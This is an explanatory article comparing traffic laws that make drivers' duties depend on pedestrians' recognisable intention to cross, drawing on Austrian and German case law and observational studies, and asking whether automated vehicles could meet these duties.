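# Can machines satisfy legal duties that depend on reading other people's intentions?

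## What is a legal duty that depends on another person's intention?

A person looking at a phone is standing at a zebra crossing as a car approaches. Whether the driver must stop depends on the country. In some countries, the driver doesn't have to give way until the person steps onto the road. In others, the driver must judge whether the person wants to cross, and breaks the law by driving past someone who clearly does.

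Rules like these create intention-dependent duties, which are legal duties that apply only if another person intends something, or that a person must carry out in light of what someone else intends. Lawyers more often deal with the intention of the person being judged, as when a criminal court asks what the accused meant to do. With an intention-dependent duty, even a well-meaning person may struggle to comply, because the difficulty is working out what someone else intends.

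Traffic law has many such duties, and drivers perform most of them without noticing. Under *Using the road (159 to 203)*, a section of the official Highway Code for England, Scotland and Wales, a driver should hold a steady course when another driver is "trying to overtake". In Germany, the first driver to reach a parking space has priority, and keeps it while driving past the space to reverse in. A second driver therefore has to judge whether the first is about to reverse in or is leaving.

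Automated vehicles, which drive themselves without a human watching the road, now face the same situations. Some are driverless, with nobody at the wheel. Legislators wrote most of the rules for people, long before such vehicles existed.

### What a person intends, does and shows

What a person at a crossing intends is distinct from what the person does and from what an observer can tell, although the three usually match. Somebody who wants to cross walks up to the kerb, looks at the traffic and steps out, and any driver can tell beforehand that they are going to cross.

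A person's intention, the outward signs of it, and what the person then does can all differ. Someone may want to cross a road and give no sign of it. The administrative tribunal of Styria, an Austrian province, held that an approaching driver could not recognise the wish to cross in a pedestrian who stood with his back to the driver (UVS Steiermark, 1996). Someone else may stand at the edge of the road, facing the traffic, while waiting for a friend. A third person may walk up meaning to cross, then turn round when the phone rings. An observer who expected that person to cross read the intention correctly but predicted the conduct wrongly.

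A legislator could attach a duty to any of these. A duty that depended on intention alone would be hard on drivers, who would break the law by passing a pedestrian whose intention nobody could have seen. German, Austrian and French legislators deal with this by adding an adverb, "recognisably" or "clearly". The duty then depends on a recognisable intention, meaning one that an attentive observer could infer from the pedestrian's behaviour. Judges still have to decide which signs are enough.

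### How legislators word the duty

The simplest rules depend on the pedestrian's position. Section 21950 of the California Vehicle Code requires a driver to yield to a pedestrian "crossing the roadway" within a marked or unmarked crosswalk. Someone on the pavement is not crossing the roadway, whatever they intend, so a driver can settle most cases by looking at where the person's feet are. This clarity disadvantages pedestrians, who have to enter the road to gain priority on it. The same section forbids them to "suddenly leave a curb" into the path of a car that is too close, so they have to judge the car's distance before stepping out.

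France used to have a rule of this kind. Article R415-11 of the 2001 road code protected pedestrians "régulièrement engagés dans la traversée" (already lawfully crossing). A decree of November 2010 added anyone "manifestant clairement l'intention de le faire" (clearly showing the intention to do so), to let people claim priority from the safety of the pavement. The government has cited both wordings to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

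Deputies asked what this meant in practice. Bernard Perrut, in *Question écrite n° 103280*, asked what sort of gesture a driver could easily spot. The government's answer, in July 2011, did not prescribe one. It listed the pedestrian's position, gestures, and a pace that indicates the wish to cross, and ended the list with an ellipsis. DEAL Guadeloupe, the state's environment and planning office there, has since issued a flyer advising pedestrians to stand visibly at the edge of the road in a posture that shows they would like to cross.

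The French duty also applies away from zebra crossings. Pedestrians must use a crossing if there is one within 50 metres, but where there is none they may cross elsewhere, and drivers must give way to them there too. German and Austrian drivers, by contrast, can tell where to look from the stripes on the road.

Section 26 of Germany's road traffic regulations (the StVO), as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, protects people on foot and in wheelchairs who "erkennbar benutzen wollen" (recognisably want to use) a crossing. Vehicles must let them cross, may then approach only at moderate speed, and must wait if necessary. Because the duty covers the approach, a driver has to judge the person's intention some way before the crossing, when the person is still far off. The driver also has to distinguish pedestrians from cyclists. According to *Kombination von Fußgänger- und Fahrradüberweg*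 (2011), by the Deutscher Bundestag's research service, a cyclist riding up to the crossing has no priority under section 26, but one who gets off and pushes the bicycle does. A Berlin court had extended the protection to a dismounted cyclist who scoots across with one foot on the pedal, a decision that other lawyers disputed.

Austria's road code has the same name and nearly the same wording. Section 9(2) protects a pedestrian who is on the crossing or "diesen erkennbar benützen will" (recognisably wants to use it), and drivers must approach slowly enough to stop in time (JUSLINE, *§ 9 StVO 1960*). As in France, a later amendment tightened the rule. The tribunal of Upper Austria identified it as the code's nineteenth (UVS Oberösterreich, 1996).

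Other statutes require both a movement and an intention. Under the *Oregon Revised Statutes*, a pedestrian is crossing when any part or extension of them "moves onto the roadway in a crosswalk with the intent to proceed". Extensions include a wheelchair, cane, crutch or bicycle, so moving the tip of a cane onto the roadway is enough movement. Somebody who reaches into the gutter for a dropped phone has also moved onto the roadway, but they are not crossing because they don't intend to proceed. The quoted wording dates from 2011, when the Oregon Legislative Assembly passed *Senate Bill 424*.

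Four years earlier, the Oregon Legislative Assembly considered *Senate Bill 573* (2007), which at first covered a pedestrian "preparing to enter" a crosswalk. Senators amended it to cover instead a pedestrian who was waiting at the kerb and "raising a hand and arm toward oncoming traffic". Drivers would have had to look for a visible gesture rather than infer that someone was preparing to cross. The 2025 edition of Oregon's statutes does not contain that rule.

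Under Rule H2 in the Highway Code's *Introduction*, drivers in Britain "should" give way to pedestrians waiting to cross at a zebra crossing or junction, and "MUST" give way to those on a zebra crossing. Breaking a "MUST" rule is a criminal offence, whereas ignoring a "should" rule does not in itself lead to prosecution, although courts may use it as evidence of liability. The priority for people waiting at junctions is a recent change, which the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency explained in *Changes to The Highway Code* (2022). The Highway Code's *Rules for pedestrians (1 to 35)* warns pedestrians that traffic does not have to stop until someone has moved onto the zebra crossing. Whether someone is "waiting to cross" depends on their intention, since two people can stand in the same place when only one of them intends to cross.

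Finally, some duties begin with an instruction. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1238* (2021) restates existing law that drivers must obey traffic signals "unless otherwise directed by a police or traffic officer", so an officer can overrule a green light with a hand gesture. The driver has to work out whether the gesture is an order or a greeting to a colleague and, if it is an order, whom it addresses and what it requires.

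Legislators sometimes reduce how much drivers must guess by specifying equipment. At German level crossings where trains have no priority, drivers must wait when a railway worker orders a halt with a white-red-white flag or a red lamp. In Oregon, drivers must stop for schoolchildren when a member of the school's traffic patrol signals that students "have entered or are about to enter" the crosswalk, so the patrol member judges the children's intentions and the driver only has to understand the signal.

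Leaving instructions aside, the wordings treat the person with the phone quite differently:

| Rule | Words that matter | What the driver owes someone standing at the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 21950 | "crossing the roadway" | No duty to yield yet |
| Oregon, section 811.028 | "with the intent to proceed" | No duty to stop until some part of the person, or a cane or wheel, is on the road |
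| Britain, rule H2 | "waiting to cross" | Should give way if the person is waiting; must do so only once they are on the zebra |
| Germany, section 26 | "erkennbar benutzen wollen" | Must let them cross if the wish to do so is recognisable |
| Austria, section 9(2) | "erkennbar benützen will" | The same |
| France, article R415-11 | "manifestant clairement l'intention" | Must give way if posture, gestures or pace clearly show the intention |

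In Austria, the Vienna Administrative Court (VGW (2018)) held that a pedestrian who walks straight up to a crossing and stops right in front of it makes the wish to cross recognisable. The court had in mind pedestrians who look at their phones.

### When the driver is a machine

The Californian, Oregonian, Austrian and French rules place the duty on the driver. The German rule places it on vehicles ("Fahrzeuge"), though its drafters were presumably thinking of the people inside. Under Britain's Highway Code, the person in the driving seat of a "self-driving" vehicle already need not monitor the road while it drives itself, though this does not make a pedestrian's intentions any easier to judge. The code uses "self-driving" for vehicles that the transport secretary has listed as automated.

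Researchers who study how road users read one another distinguish implicit from explicit communication. Implicit communication happens through movement, such as slowing down, stepping forward or stopping at the kerb. Explicit communication uses acts meant to signal, such as a wave, a nod, a horn or flashed headlights. Pedestrians can use explicit signals to claim priority or to waive it, for example by motioning a driver to go ahead.

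Laws on crossings rely mostly on implicit signals. UVS Tirol (2001), another Austrian tribunal, treated gaze and walking direction as the usual evidence of intention, and a hand signal or nod as permitted but unnecessary. Oregon's abandoned bill would have required an explicit signal. British drivers should not wave, flash their lights or sound the horn to invite people across a zebra crossing, because another vehicle may be coming.

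Automated vehicles handle the same problem with intention prediction, in which a model estimates, usually as a probability, whether a person will do something such as cross within the next few seconds. The name is a little loose, since the model predicts conduct rather than intention. The closest these statutes come to this kind of prediction is an Oregon rule that requires drivers to stop when a blind pedestrian with a white cane or guide dog is "crossing or about to cross".

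In other cases, forecasting fits the legal duty less well. Suppose the person with the phone recognisably wants to cross, the car drives on, and the person then changes their mind and walks away. A model that gave a low probability of crossing made a good forecast, but under the German or Austrian wording the car should still have let the person cross, because the duty arose when the intention became recognisable. Skill at forecasting what people do next is therefore good evidence of the skill these laws demand, but it is not quite the same skill.

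Whether a machine can satisfy such a duty involves several separate questions. One is whether it can read signs such as a person's gaze, their walking direction, or an officer's hand signals.

Another question is whether a machine can act rightly on an uncertain reading. A model may estimate a 40 per cent chance that a person will cross, but the car has to do something definite. Lawmakers sometimes provide a default rule for when the signs are unclear. When overtaking, for example, the Highway Code requires drivers to stay behind a road user who is indicating right, even if they believe that person has forgotten to cancel the signal. Stopping for everybody near a crossing would also be a default rule, and simple to program, but the Upper Austrian tribunal doubted that the legislature could have meant to require this.

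In *Question écrite n° 103869*, Philippe Meunier asked the French government who has to prove that a pedestrian showed an intention to cross. The government replied that a driver who contests the offence must prove that the pedestrian gave no clear sign, for example by calling witnesses. In 2011, when the government replied, a driver who could not prove this faced a fine of 135 euros and the loss of four licence points. A decree of September 2018 raised the loss to six points. A car that records everything around it might make this easier to prove, but the penalty may be harder to apply to a self-driving vehicle. In Britain, the person in the seat is not responsible for how such a vehicle drives while it is properly in control, and the vehicle has no licence from which to take points.

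## How do courts decide that an intention was recognisable?

In the Vienna case of the pedestrian with the phone (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2018), the judge explained each test he used to decide what the man had recognisably wanted. The case is a good place to start because the driver and the pedestrian agreed on nearly all the facts.

On the evening of 5 May 2018, a lorry driver in Vienna wanted to turn right into a side street. A man was walking towards the zebra crossing over that street. Both stopped briefly, and the man hesitated for four or five seconds. Then both set off at the same moment, and the man had to step back. The driver stopped only to hear what the man had to say, and by then the lorry was entirely on the crossing.

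The police fined the driver 120 euros. He appealed, arguing that he had braked properly and then driven on at walking pace because the man had looked only at his phone and given no sign of wanting to cross. The judge upheld the fine.

### The tests in the Vienna judgment

The judge first had to decide whether the man's intention to cross was recognisable. It was, because the man had approached directly and stopped at the edge. He didn't have to look at the driver or make any sign.

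The driver's main argument was that the man had then stood there looking at his phone. The judge held that neither a short stop nor a failure to make eye contact is a waiver, because a pedestrian may trust a driver to give way without first looking at the driver. A driver may conclude that someone does not want to cross only after that person has lingered for longer, and four or five seconds was too short.

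He did not say how long would be enough. The same court, the Landesverwaltungsgericht Wien, restated these tests in *RS Lvwg 2020/6/22 VGW-031/006/819/2020* (2020), but it referred only to a short hesitation and no longer gave a number of seconds.

The last test applies when a driver has waited and has good reason to think that the person is staying put. If the person then shows that they want to cross after all, the driver must let them, as far as that is still possible. The Vienna driver would have lost on this test alone. The man's first step showed that he wanted to cross, and the lorry had only just begun to move, so the driver could have stopped at once.

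### When a pedestrian gives up priority

For the rules on waiver, the judge drew on decisions of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court. In 1963 the court held that a pedestrian who stops on a crossing because a car is coming has not clearly allowed the car to pass, especially if the driver hasn't slowed down. In 1964 it held that a driver may assume a pedestrian is giving way voluntarily only if eye contact has led to concrete, visible reactions that justify the assumption. In 1988 it held that a driver who forces a pedestrian to jump back off the crossing has broken the law.

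The 1963 and 1988 decisions were about people already on the crossing. Since October 1994, Austria has also protected people who merely want to use it. The Vienna judge applied the old decisions to a man waiting in front of the crossing, without commenting on the difference.

The driver argued that the man was absorbed in his phone, which suggested he wasn't claiming priority. The 1964 test undermines this argument, because someone who hasn't looked up cannot have reacted to the driver, and so cannot have waived priority.

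The requirement that a waiver be voluntary matters because drivers can cause the behaviour they later rely on. If a car keeps coming, a sensible pedestrian stops, and the driver can then describe the stop as permission. The highest court rejected this defence in 1963 and again in VwGH (2022). UVS Oberösterreich applied the same reasoning to people still at the kerb. A driver cannot claim that a pedestrian no longer "wanted" to cross if the pedestrian no longer dared to because the car was approaching at unchanged speed.

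In UVS Steiermark (1994), a slight movement of the pedestrian's head and hand was enough for a genuine waiver. The tribunal noted that the pedestrian made it while the driver could still have stopped. The timing bears on whether the waiver was voluntary, since a pedestrian who waves on a car that couldn't have stopped anyway isn't giving anything up.

A waiver also binds only the person who makes it. UVS Tirol held that if three people are waiting and one waves the car on, the driver must still expect either of the others to claim priority. A person who leaves such a group to cross does not normally count as having stepped out suddenly.

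### What an attentive driver would have seen

The Vienna driver may well have believed that the man was staying where he was, but this did not help him because the standard is objective. Judges ask what an attentive driver would have recognised from the pedestrian's behaviour, so a driver who sincerely misreads clear signs still breaks the rule. In UVS Tirol (2004) and UVS Kärnten (2004), two other Austrian tribunals used the same formula, that the intention must be objectively recognisable from the pedestrian's behaviour as a whole.

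The objective standard can also help a driver. UVS Steiermark (1996) concerned a woman with a dog on a lead. The driver was travelling at 20 to 30 kilometres an hour and, by his own account, never noticed her. In the first of two photographs before the tribunal, his car was just short of the crossing and she was on the pavement, facing away from him. In the second, she had stepped onto the road, still facing away, and his car was about two metres from her and almost clear of the crossing. She probably did intend to cross, but the tribunal dropped the case because an approaching driver could not have told. The Vienna driver, by contrast, lost even though he had seen the pedestrian and thought about him.

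Austrian law leaves a little room for the driver's own circumstances, but only after the authorities have established the breach. The law then presumes that the driver was negligent, and the driver has to show otherwise. The Vienna driver admitted that he had seen the man approaching, and named nothing that had prevented him from stopping. The driver in the Tyrolean case of 2004 could not remember the incident, and the tribunal upheld his fine of 72 euros. That decision gives little guidance on which signs count, because the police officer who reported him could no longer describe the road conditions or the stopping distance. The tribunal accepted the officer's conclusion that a pedestrian had recognisably wanted to cross.

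The Styrian and Vienna decisions are hard to reconcile on whether pedestrians must look at the traffic to show that they intend to cross. The Styrian tribunal held that the woman's intention would have been recognisable only if she had at least looked towards the traffic coming from the left. By that test, the man with the phone had not shown his intention either. The facts differ, since he had walked straight up to the crossing and stopped, whereas nobody established how the woman had come to be standing there. But the Vienna judge's reasoning rules out a general requirement to look. His decision is the later one, and his court has repeated it. In Germany, *Zebrastreifen* (Rudolph and Stimpel, 2025), a guide from a pedestrians' association, similarly advises drivers to assume that anyone waiting at the edge of the crossing wants to use it, even someone looking the other way. The association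 lobbies for pedestrians, so its guide carries less weight than a judgment would.

### When the signs are unclear

The clearest Austrian default rule comes from a tribunal, UVS Oberösterreich. Two schoolchildren were already standing in front of a crossing when a driver was 40 metres away, but he did not slow down. The tribunal held that he should have slowed down before judging the children's intentions. It added that, especially with children, a driver in doubt must assume, at least at first, that they want to cross.

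The order matters because slowing down gives the driver time to judge. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers 40 metres in just under three seconds. The tribunal calculated that a driver who had slowed to 20 could have stopped in just under six metres. At that speed he could have watched the children from close by, and the tribunal would have accepted his judgment if he had concluded that they did not want to cross. If he had been wrong, he could still have stopped for them.

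The presumption is therefore provisional. Drivers must slow down because of it, but they keep some discretion about whether to stop.

Surrounding events can also remove doubt about an intention. In the Carinthian case of 2004, two children stood at the roadside and the oncoming traffic had already stopped to let them cross. The tribunal held that these facts together showed that the children obviously wanted to cross. The accused driver could have learned this from the other drivers' behaviour, even if he had found the children's own behaviour hard to interpret.

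A court that is unsure whether a pedestrian waved a driver on must allow for the possibility, although a driver who is unsure must not assume it. In Landesverwaltungsgericht Vorarlberg's *TE Lvwg Erkenntnis 2022/12/5 LVwG-1-185/2022-R9* (2022), a police officer in a parked patrol car saw a lorry driver pass a woman with a dog who was waiting at a crossing. The officer noticed no wave, but the lorry briefly blocked her view as it passed. The driver did not remember that morning, but argued that the woman might have waved him on while the officer's view was blocked. The court quashed his 60-euro fine because it could not rule this out.

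This is consistent with the presumption of negligence in the Vienna case, because that presumption applies only after the authorities have proved the breach. But it is the opposite of the French position, which puts the burden of proof on the driver.

### The German view, and the principle of trust

Since 1964, thirty years longer than Austrian law, German law has protected people who recognisably want to cross. German lawyers use the same objective formula as the Austrian tribunals but disagree with them about when the driver has to start being careful. According to Grosse-Wilde and Wierichs (2009), in *Der Schutzzweck der Norm am Zebrastreifen*, the prevailing German view is that drivers have to slow down at a zebra crossing only once somebody's intention to cross becomes recognisable. Until then they may approach at normal speed, whereas the Austrian rule requires a speed at which they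 can stop.

The difference is smaller in practice than it looks. The schoolchildren in Upper Austria would have triggered the German duty too, since they were standing in front of the crossing. Rudolph and Stimpel add that a driver who cannot see the whole crossing, or the pavement beside it, must expect someone to be there. The views give different results mainly for people whose behaviour is ambiguous, such as a man strolling along the pavement who might turn to cross.

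Grosse-Wilde and Wierichs discuss such a man in a problem for law students. A getaway driver is speeding towards a zebra crossing. A man who has been walking along the road leaps onto the crossing after his runaway dog, and the car kills him. The driver could not have seen him in time even at a lawful speed, but should have been slowing down anyway for a woman on the other side who was plainly about to cross. Wierichs argued that the driver is not guilty of negligent homicide because the man had shown no intention to cross, so the driver owed him no duty to stop. Grosse-Wilde thought the result defensible but doubted that someone so fixed on his dog had knowingly accepted the risk.

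To reach her answer, Wierichs had to distinguish a 1965 case in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) upheld a conviction. One woman was waiting at a crossing when a second woman arrived, paused briefly, stepped out and was killed by a lorry. Wierichs thought the man with the dog would also have deserved protection if he had paused before stepping out. On this reasoning, a pause at the kerb is evidence that somebody wants to cross, whereas the Vienna driver took a pause as evidence of the opposite.

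Both countries' rules rest on what German lawyers call the Vertrauensgrundsatz, the principle of trust, which the BGH restated in *Schadensersatz nach unfallbedingter Kollision eines Fahrzeugs mit Fußgänger* (2023). Road users who obey the rules may expect others not to cause danger by breaking them, as long as the visible traffic situation gives no reason to think otherwise. Without a principle like this, traffic would hardly move, because drivers would have to prepare for every pedestrian to jump out.

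The 2023 case shows when a driver can no longer trust a pedestrian to stop. Late one evening, a man ran across a road about 12.5 metres wide, at a place where cars had priority, and a car coming from his right hit him in the far lane. The lower court decided that the driver could rely on him to stop at the centre line. The BGH disagreed and sent the case back. On the lower court's findings, the driver could have watched the man from his first step onto the road. The man was running and didn't pause, and the lower court had not established that he showed any sign of having seen the car, such as a glance towards it. A sensible appraisal of these facts would have given the driver reason to doubt that he would stop.

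Pedestrians may rely on the principle too. In OGH (1979), Austria's Supreme Court held that a pedestrian with priority may trust approaching drivers to keep to a speed at which they can stop. HVBG's *Haftung des PKW-Fahrers, der einen Fußgänger auf einem gekennzeichneten Fußgängerweg anfährt* (1983), a bulletin for accident insurers, describes a 1982 judgment of Germany's BGH about a drunk man hit by a car on a crossing. The BGH held that pedestrians must at least glance to the sides before stepping out, and must wait if a car is dangerously close. But it found that the man had done nothing wrong, because the car was still about 70 metres away when he stepped onto the well-lit crossing, and he did not have to keep watching it.

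A missing glance had three different effects in these cases. In Styria in 1996 it suggested that the pedestrian did not want to cross, in Vienna it made no difference, and in the 2023 case it was a reason to expect the man to keep running. The last two are compatible, since a person who has not seen a car may want to cross and may fail to stop for it. Under both, a driver who notices that a pedestrian isn't looking has no excuse for driving on.

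### The tests as a procedure

Put in order, the Austrian tests come close to a set of instructions for a driver approaching a zebra crossing without traffic lights:

1. Watch the crossing and the pavement on both sides, and slow down enough to be able to stop.
2. Let anyone cross who is on your half of the crossing or approaching it.
3. Treat anyone who walks straight to the crossing, or stops right in front of it, as wanting to cross, even if they aren't looking at you.
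4. If you are in doubt, assume at first that the person wants to cross, above all if it is a child.
5. Drive on if the person has clearly and voluntarily waved you through, provided that nobody else is waiting.
6. Drive on, too, if the person plainly does not want to cross, for instance because they have lingered there for some time.
7. If the person starts to cross after all, stop again if you still can.

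The second instruction reflects a limit on the duty. Under OGH (1969), drivers do not always have to stop, but they must let the pedestrian cross safely and unhindered. UVS Steiermark (1997) accordingly cleared a driver who passed a crossing while a woman was setting out from the far side, because his car was already past the crossing when she reached the middle of the road.

Some of these instructions need only measurement. The speed at which a vehicle can stop within a given distance is a matter of arithmetic, and whether a pedestrian on the far side will reach the vehicle's half of the road before it has passed is mostly arithmetic too. A sensor can detect that someone has stopped within a metre of the crossing, or has started moving after standing still. The rule on eye contact makes the task easier, because at this stage the machine does not need to tell where a person is looking.

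It is hard to tell whether a pedestrian is walking "straight" to a crossing, because many people who walk towards one are only passing it. Until they turn or stop, their path looks much like that of someone who means to cross. The Tyrolean tribunal of 2004 quoted a legal commentary according to which the pedestrian's distance from the crossing does not matter. A programmer could set a distance and an angle, but would not find either in the Austrian decisions.

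Waiver calls for more judgment. The observer has to tell a slight movement of the head and hand from a shrug, decide whether the person aimed it at this driver, and check that the person was giving way freely rather than out of fear of the car. A driver who misses a waiver waits a few seconds unnecessarily, but a driver who mistakenly sees one commits an offence. A machine could therefore comply with the rule on waiver by ignoring every wave.

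An automated car would also have to recognise when someone plainly does not want to cross, or it would wait indefinitely for a person who is only meeting a friend. The 2001 Tyrolean decision exempts drivers where the person is clearly neither looking nor walking towards the road, but the man with the phone was not looking at the road either. In his case the direct approach he had made counted against the driver, so an observer needs to know how someone came to be standing at the kerb as well as how they are standing now. The Vienna decisions do not fix how long a driver must wait. A programmed wait of five seconds would be too short under the 2018 judgment, while sixty seconds would probably satisfy a court but annoy the drivers behind.

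A car close behind complicates the driver's judgment. Rudolph and Stimpel consider a driver in this position who sees a person standing at the edge of the crossing. In their view, the driver must brake and risk a rear-end collision only if the person might start to cross, and may drive on if the person certainly won't. They add, "wie immer sich das aus dem Auto einschätzen lässt" (however one is supposed to judge that from a car).

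## How do drivers and pedestrians show each other what they will do?

Many times a day, drivers judge what other road users will do, and researchers have watched them at crossings, junctions and narrow streets to learn how they do it. Most of the researchers wanted to know which human signals an automated vehicle would have to understand or replace. They broadly agree that road users rely mainly on each other's movements, and they disagree about the role of eye contact. They have also counted gestures, but the counts don't show how many a machine could safely miss.

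### Six crossing places in three cities

*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) reports observations made for interACT, a European research project on automated vehicles. In late 2017, small teams observed traffic at six places without traffic lights in Leeds, Munich and Athens, on urban roads with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Only one, a zebra crossing in Munich, gave pedestrians priority.

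One observer chose a pedestrian who was heading for the road as a vehicle approached, and a second watched the driver. They started observing when the pedestrian was two to five metres from the road, called out what they saw, and finished when the pedestrian reached the other side. Of 989 observations, 701 were interactions, meaning the pedestrian and the vehicle approached the same space at about the same time.

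Drivers and pedestrians rarely used explicit signals. No driver sounded the horn, two flashed their headlights, and 19 of the 475 whose hands the observers could record made a hand gesture. Pedestrians made hand gestures in 38 interactions, about one in twenty. But 89 per cent of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle, and most slowed down or stopped before crossing.

| Place | Interactions | Pedestrian looked towards vehicle | Pedestrian gestured | Driver gestured | Driver slowed for pedestrian |
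|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, intersection | 200 | 88% | 8 of 199 | 3 of 138 | 30% |
| Athens, intersection | 211 | 86% | 9 of 211 | 5 of 168 | 17% |
| Munich, intersection | 107 | 88% | 4 of 107 | 5 of 50 | 21% |
| Munich, traffic island | 87 | 98% | 9 of 87 | 3 of 53 | 11% |
| Munich, away from any crossing | 25 | 80% | 0 of 25 | not recorded | 0% |
| Munich, zebra crossing | 71 | 93% | 8 of 71 | 3 of 66 | 73% |

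Drivers slowed far more often at the zebra crossing than anywhere else. This is the largest difference in the table, and the legal rule probably explains it. Even there, 10 of the 71 vehicles passed the pedestrian. Lee and colleagues suggest that some drivers failed to give way because pedestrians stood in unclear places and were hard to predict. They didn't interview the drivers, so impatience would explain the figures just as well.

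Differences between the cities are harder to interpret. Nearly four in ten pedestrians at the Leeds and Athens intersections crossed without stopping, compared with 3 per cent in Munich. But the Leeds site was beside a university, and the observers judged 83 per cent of the pedestrians there to be between 18 and 30. In Athens, 65 per cent were men walking alone. Road layout and traffic density also differed, and the researchers advise caution about cultural explanations.

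At the three intersections, an interviewer also asked some of the pedestrians what information they had just relied on. In Leeds and Athens, they named information from the vehicle, such as its speed and distance, much more often than information from the driver. About half of the pedestrians in those two cities said they had used nothing from the driver. In Munich only about a fifth said so, but just 14 people answered. Across the three cities, 27 per cent said they had used eye contact to show that they wanted to cross, and pedestrians in Athens were the most likely to say this.

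In *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, Dey and Terken (2017) found that explicit signals between drivers and pedestrians are rare. They argued that pedestrians learn much more from a car's movement than from the driver, and that they look for the driver's eyes only when the car does something unexpected, to check that the driver has seen them.

### Looking before crossing

Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017) report in *Agreeing to Cross* that pedestrians communicate without words in more than 90 per cent of cases. They took 346 clips, each 5 to 15 seconds long, from about 240 hours of driving filmed by cameras behind the windscreens of two cars. The clips contain 654 samples of pedestrian behaviour.

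The two studies largely agree on what pedestrians did but describe it differently. Rasouli and colleagues count looking at the traffic as a form of communication, and about nine in ten of their pedestrians looked, much as in the interACT study. The researchers recorded only 13 hand gestures and 11 nods, which made up about 15 per cent of pedestrians' responses to drivers. The rest were movements such as stopping, slowing down or clearing the path.

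A pedestrian may, however, look at a car to see how fast it is coming, to show the driver that they want to cross, or both. The clips fit the first reason well, because people looked when they needed the information. About a tenth crossed without looking. In more than half of those cases the car was over ten seconds away or already stopping, and nobody crossed without looking when a car was less than two seconds away.

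The Styrian tribunal's requirement that pedestrians look at the traffic therefore matched what pedestrians ordinarily do. But looking is weak evidence on its own that someone is about to cross, because many people who look do not then cross. In a third of the sequences in which nobody crossed, the pedestrian was waiting at the kerb and looking at the traffic. Some of these pedestrians presumably wanted to cross and were waiting for a gap.

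Standing still is just as ambiguous. Rasouli and colleagues note that pedestrians may do it before crossing or in reaction to what the driver has done. To apply the Austrian rule on pedestrians who stop because of a car, an observer has to know what the car was doing beforehand.

A pedestrian's intention can be unclear even on film. The researchers classed it as ambiguous in 56 of the 654 samples, for example because the person was standing well away from the crossing point. Four-fifths of the clips came from Ukraine, nearly all of those from the city of Kremenchuk, so the dataset is better evidence about drivers and pedestrians there than in Vienna or California.

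### Can pedestrians see the driver's eyes?

Many people regard eye contact as central to crossing a road. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, call it perhaps the most important part of social interaction and say that pedestrians commonly use it to show that they intend to cross. California's driver handbook has advised pedestrians to make eye contact with approaching drivers.

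AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, tested whether pedestrians can see a driver's eyes. They photographed one car from a pedestrian's position, at six distances from 5 to 30 metres and in nine kinds of light, including shade, glare and night. The driver looked ahead in some photographs and at the camera in others, and in the rest the seat was empty. One group of 180 people, recruited online, were asked whether there was a driver, and another group of 180 were asked where the driver was looking.

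In 71 per cent of trials, participants answered that they couldn't see whether there was a driver, and in 87 per cent they answered that they couldn't see where the driver was looking. At 15 metres, 91 per cent of answers about the driver's gaze were "can't see", and even at 5 metres the figure was about 60 per cent. When participants did say where the driver was looking, they were right only 60 per cent of the time, little better than guessing between two possibilities.

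Before the test, two-thirds of the same participants said they try to make eye contact before crossing where there are no lights, and 79 per cent believed that pedestrians can do so through a windscreen. Afterwards, only 53 per cent still believed this. AlAdawy and colleagues suggest that pedestrians look at a car, see it slow down, and conclude that the driver has responded to their look.

The researchers argue from these results that pedestrians usually decide to cross too early for eye contact to affect the decision. A car travelling at 20 miles per hour covers 30 metres in a little over three seconds, which they take to be less time than pedestrians want for crossing. Anyone who crosses in front of such a car must therefore have decided before the driver became visible.

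The argument holds for pedestrians who walk in front of a car that keeps its speed. It is weaker at a zebra crossing, where a cautious pedestrian may wait until the car has almost stopped a few metres away. Photographs also leave out movement, and a turning head or a lifted hand may be easier to notice than the direction of someone's eyes. The study gives good reason to doubt that most crossings depend on eye contact, but eye contact may still matter when the car is moving at walking pace.

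In *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (2022), Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues showed online participants videos of an approaching car and asked them to hold down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. Participants held it down more when the driver made eye contact.

Drivers may also respond to a pedestrian's eyes, which are easier to see than a driver's because they are not behind glass. In a 2015 experiment by Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings*, pedestrians at a crossing either looked drivers in the eye or looked above their heads. Significantly more drivers stopped for pedestrians who looked them in the eye. The researchers could not say why. Drivers may have taken the stare as an order to stop, or it may have created a moment of friendliness.

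This finding is compatible with the photograph results, because the photographs tested what pedestrians can see and the experiment tested how drivers behave when looked at. A pedestrian who looks slightly over a driver's head at a crossing shows nearly the same wish to cross as one who looks the driver in the eye, so the extra drivers who stopped for eye contact were probably yielding to social pressure. Programmers can avoid this difference by making a car yield at the same rate to both pedestrians.

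The photographs suggest that pedestrians usually cannot see a driver's eyes from 15 metres. If so, the eye contact that Austria's 1964 test requires for a pedestrian's waiver can happen only over the last few metres, when the car is moving slowly or standing still.

### Narrow streets and unclear priority

Lee and colleagues warn that their results come from roads with a 50 km/h limit, and that people may signal more at lower speeds, over short distances and in deadlocks. In a deadlock, neither road user has priority and neither can pass until the other gives way. A common example is two cars meeting on a street that parked cars have narrowed to one lane.

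In *Communication Between Drivers in a Road Bottleneck Scenario*, Schuler, Quante and colleagues (2022) analysed 100 filmed encounters between drivers in Braunschweig, Germany, at a place where widened pavements on both sides narrow the road by almost two metres. The speed limit was 30 km/h, and neither direction had priority.

Researchers counted 838 signals, and nearly all of them were movements. The drivers worked out how to pass each other by steering and braking. The only explicit signals were a few hand gestures, three of which came after the cars had passed each other and looked like thanks.

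The driver who went second made the first change in 77 per cent of the encounters, usually by slowing down or moving towards the side of the road. Of the drivers who went first, 42 per cent kept going straight at the same speed.

An earlier German observational study, *Interaction at the Bottleneck* (2020), by Rettenmaier, Requena Witzig and Bengler, also found that drivers rely almost exclusively on movement. In that study the first driver to arrive usually went first, whereas in Braunschweig the second to arrive went first in 60 per cent of encounters. Schuler and colleagues suspect this was because a side road near the bottleneck made drivers from one direction slow down for other reasons. A car programmed with the rule "first come, first served" would have misjudged most encounters in Braunschweig.

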